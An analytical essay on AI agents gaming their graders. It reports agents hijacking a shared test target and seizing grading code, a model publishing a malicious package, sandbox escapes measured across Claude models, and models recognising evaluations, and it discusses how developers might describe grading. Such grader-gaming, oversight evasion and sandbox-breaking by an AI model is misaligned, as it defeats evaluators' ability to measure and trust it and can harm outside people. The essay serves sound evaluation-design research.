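| 17:00 | An agent replaces the programs that accept connections to its target, which other agents are also using |
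| 17:34 | Agents capture a flag with a working exploit for a flaw in the target software |
| 17:37 | OpenAI starts to shut down the test |

OpenAI's timeline records the flag capture at 17:34 as a solution to the intended challenge, even though an agent had already taken over a target 44 minutes earlier. If the same agent did both, it developed an exploit after it could probably have read the flag directly. It may have done this to produce a record that would satisfy a judge, or to do the task as instructed. The timeline does not show whether these were the agents that had the grading code, or what they believed about their grader.

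The episode is still evidence that better-aimed attacks do not need many agents. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face and learned nothing useful about their grader there. Five agents that built on their predecessors' work and searched OpenAI's own systems obtained grading code. In the model's terms, s was much higher for these five because they searched where the grading code was.

This case also shows that correcting agents' beliefs about scoring might achieve little on its own. If these agents had known from the beginning how their grader worked, they would have had no reason to take its code. But they might still have wanted control of their targets, because it would have helped them get the flag whether the grading was lax or strict.

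Shepparton News reports that OpenAI's agents had also cheated on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies what AI agents can do and what drives them, compared this to a boy who cheats in every class, not just computer class. If the problem is that general, developers would have to correct agents' beliefs about one grader after another, which they would not have to do if the agents cared more about the harm.

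### Recognizing a test

An accurate picture of the world includes knowing whether a situation is a test, and models are getting better at this. According to MINT Research (2026), Claude Opus 5 mentioned the possibility of a test only 9.8% of the time in misalignment testing without prompting, but it reliably told tests from real use when asked. A model may therefore be much better at recognizing tests than its unprompted remarks suggest.

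When AISI tested a newer model, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This is far higher than the earlier figure, but the numbers come from different tests, so they don't establish a trend.

Considering that a task might be a test is also different from recognizing a test. The 96% figure covers only tests, so it can't distinguish a model that recognizes them from one that is suspicious of everything. If the model had the same suspicion in 96% of its real work, the suspicion would carry no information about whether a task was a test, but if the rate in real work were only 1%, it would separate tests from real work very well.

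A model that suspects a test everywhere may treat real people as part of an exercise, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it published a malicious package. A model that can tell tests from real use will not make that mistake, but its developers learn less from testing it, because it may behave well in tests for reasons that don't apply elsewhere.

A model that suspects it is being tested may also do more harm or less, depending on what it thinks the test is for. If it believes it is in a hacking exercise, it may conclude that nobody can get hurt, which lowers m. If it believes somebody is judging its conduct, it has a reason to behave well even if it doesn't care about the harm. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, Mythos 5 usually believed it was in a hacking exercise, and it did severe harm in most runs. The model AISI tested was considering whether its conduct was being judged.

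### A more capable model that did less harm

In the model above, greater ability makes attacks more attractive if nothing else changes, but in practice developers change other things too. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in a sandbox Anthropic had deliberately weakened, Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Mythos 5.2, a newer and more capable model, did so in 3.1%.

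Harm therefore need not rise with ability. But Mythos 5.2 may have behaved well because it suspected a test. If it stayed inside the sandbox whenever it was suspicious and otherwise broke the rules as often as Mythos 5, it would have had to be suspicious in about 92% of scenarios to bring the rate of rule-breaking down to 3.1%. AISI's figure of 96% comes from a different test, but it makes such a high rate of suspicion plausible.

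Results from a third model make this explanation less likely. Claude Opus 5.5 broke the rules in 3.3% of scenarios, almost the same rate as Mythos 5.2, even though Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models. If suspicion were the main cause of good behavior, Opus 5.5 should have done noticeably worse. This is not conclusive, because models may have suspicions they don't voice. Anthropic also says that the suspicion makes Mythos 5.2's behavior in the real world harder to predict.

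The most natural reading is that Anthropic's training made both newer models less willing to leave a sandbox. The numbers don't show whether the models began to care about the harm, learned to follow this particular kind of rule, or became less inclined to persist with blocked tasks. Only caring about the harm would be likely to carry over to a situation that looks nothing like a sandbox.

### Should developers tell agents how their grader works?

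Telling agents the truth about how they are scored takes almost no effort, and it would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face in July. But it risks showing them what the grader doesn't check. If OpenAI had announced that no one would check how agents got their flags, it would have avoided the attack but ended up with worthless test scores.

Explaining the scoring to the model would have been worth the risk of inflated scores in this case, because inflated scores on a hacking test mostly lead to more caution than necessary. But cheating on a test of honesty or obedience makes a model look safer than it is. If a developer explained what such a test rewards, the test would mostly measure whether the model can follow the explanation.

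Developers can also tell agents what counts without revealing how they check it, just as a teacher can tell students that copied work will fail without explaining how copying is detected. The July agents' instructions included something like a statement of what counts, namely that any other approach would fail. But that statement was false, and it pointed the agents toward the belief that led to the harm.

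Even a true rule is not enough for agents with impossible tasks, because they expect to fail if they follow it. A developer could give some credit for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. In the first example, an agent that is certain of the check gains 0.04 by looking for a way past it. If an honest report is worth 0.1, the agent will report the problem instead. This credit works when the grading is strict, the case in which knowing the truth about the grader doesn't help. When the grading is lax, the agent would still prefer to submit its computed flag, since that earns a full pass.

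Credit for giving up may lead agents to report hard tasks as impossible. The grader would need to tell hard tasks from impossible ones, which ExploitGym's developers could not always do. Credit of this size would also not restrain a much more capable agent. If s were 0.5 and c were 0.001, looking for a way past the check would be worth 0.499.

Any statement about grading also has to be credible. In the first example, an agent that is 95% sure there is a check stops looking only when it becomes less than 20% sure. A statement that there is no check can lower its confidence that far only if the agent is at least 76 times as likely to be told this when it is true as when it is false. If a developer makes the statement in every run without a check, it can make it falsely in no more than about 1.3% of the runs with one. For the more capable agent, which keeps looking until its confidence falls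 below 0.2%, the limit is about one run in 9,500.

Developers sometimes have good reasons to deceive agents. OpenAI is adding what it calls "deception-based tripwires" to its research systems. These tripwires catch intruders by offering them something false. Many safety tests also depend on made-up situations. Agents that know about these practices from the internet or their training data have reason to doubt what developers tell them about grading.

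Developers could limit the damage by not deceiving agents about scoring. A developer could still plant false credentials in its network and invent companies for its tests, but it would never lie about what earns a pass or what happens to an agent that reports a broken task. Agents could check whether the developer was being honest about scoring if it let them see the results of earlier runs. This rule would be hardest to follow in tests of whether a model cheats when it thinks nobody is looking, since those tests require the model to be wrong about whether it is being watched.
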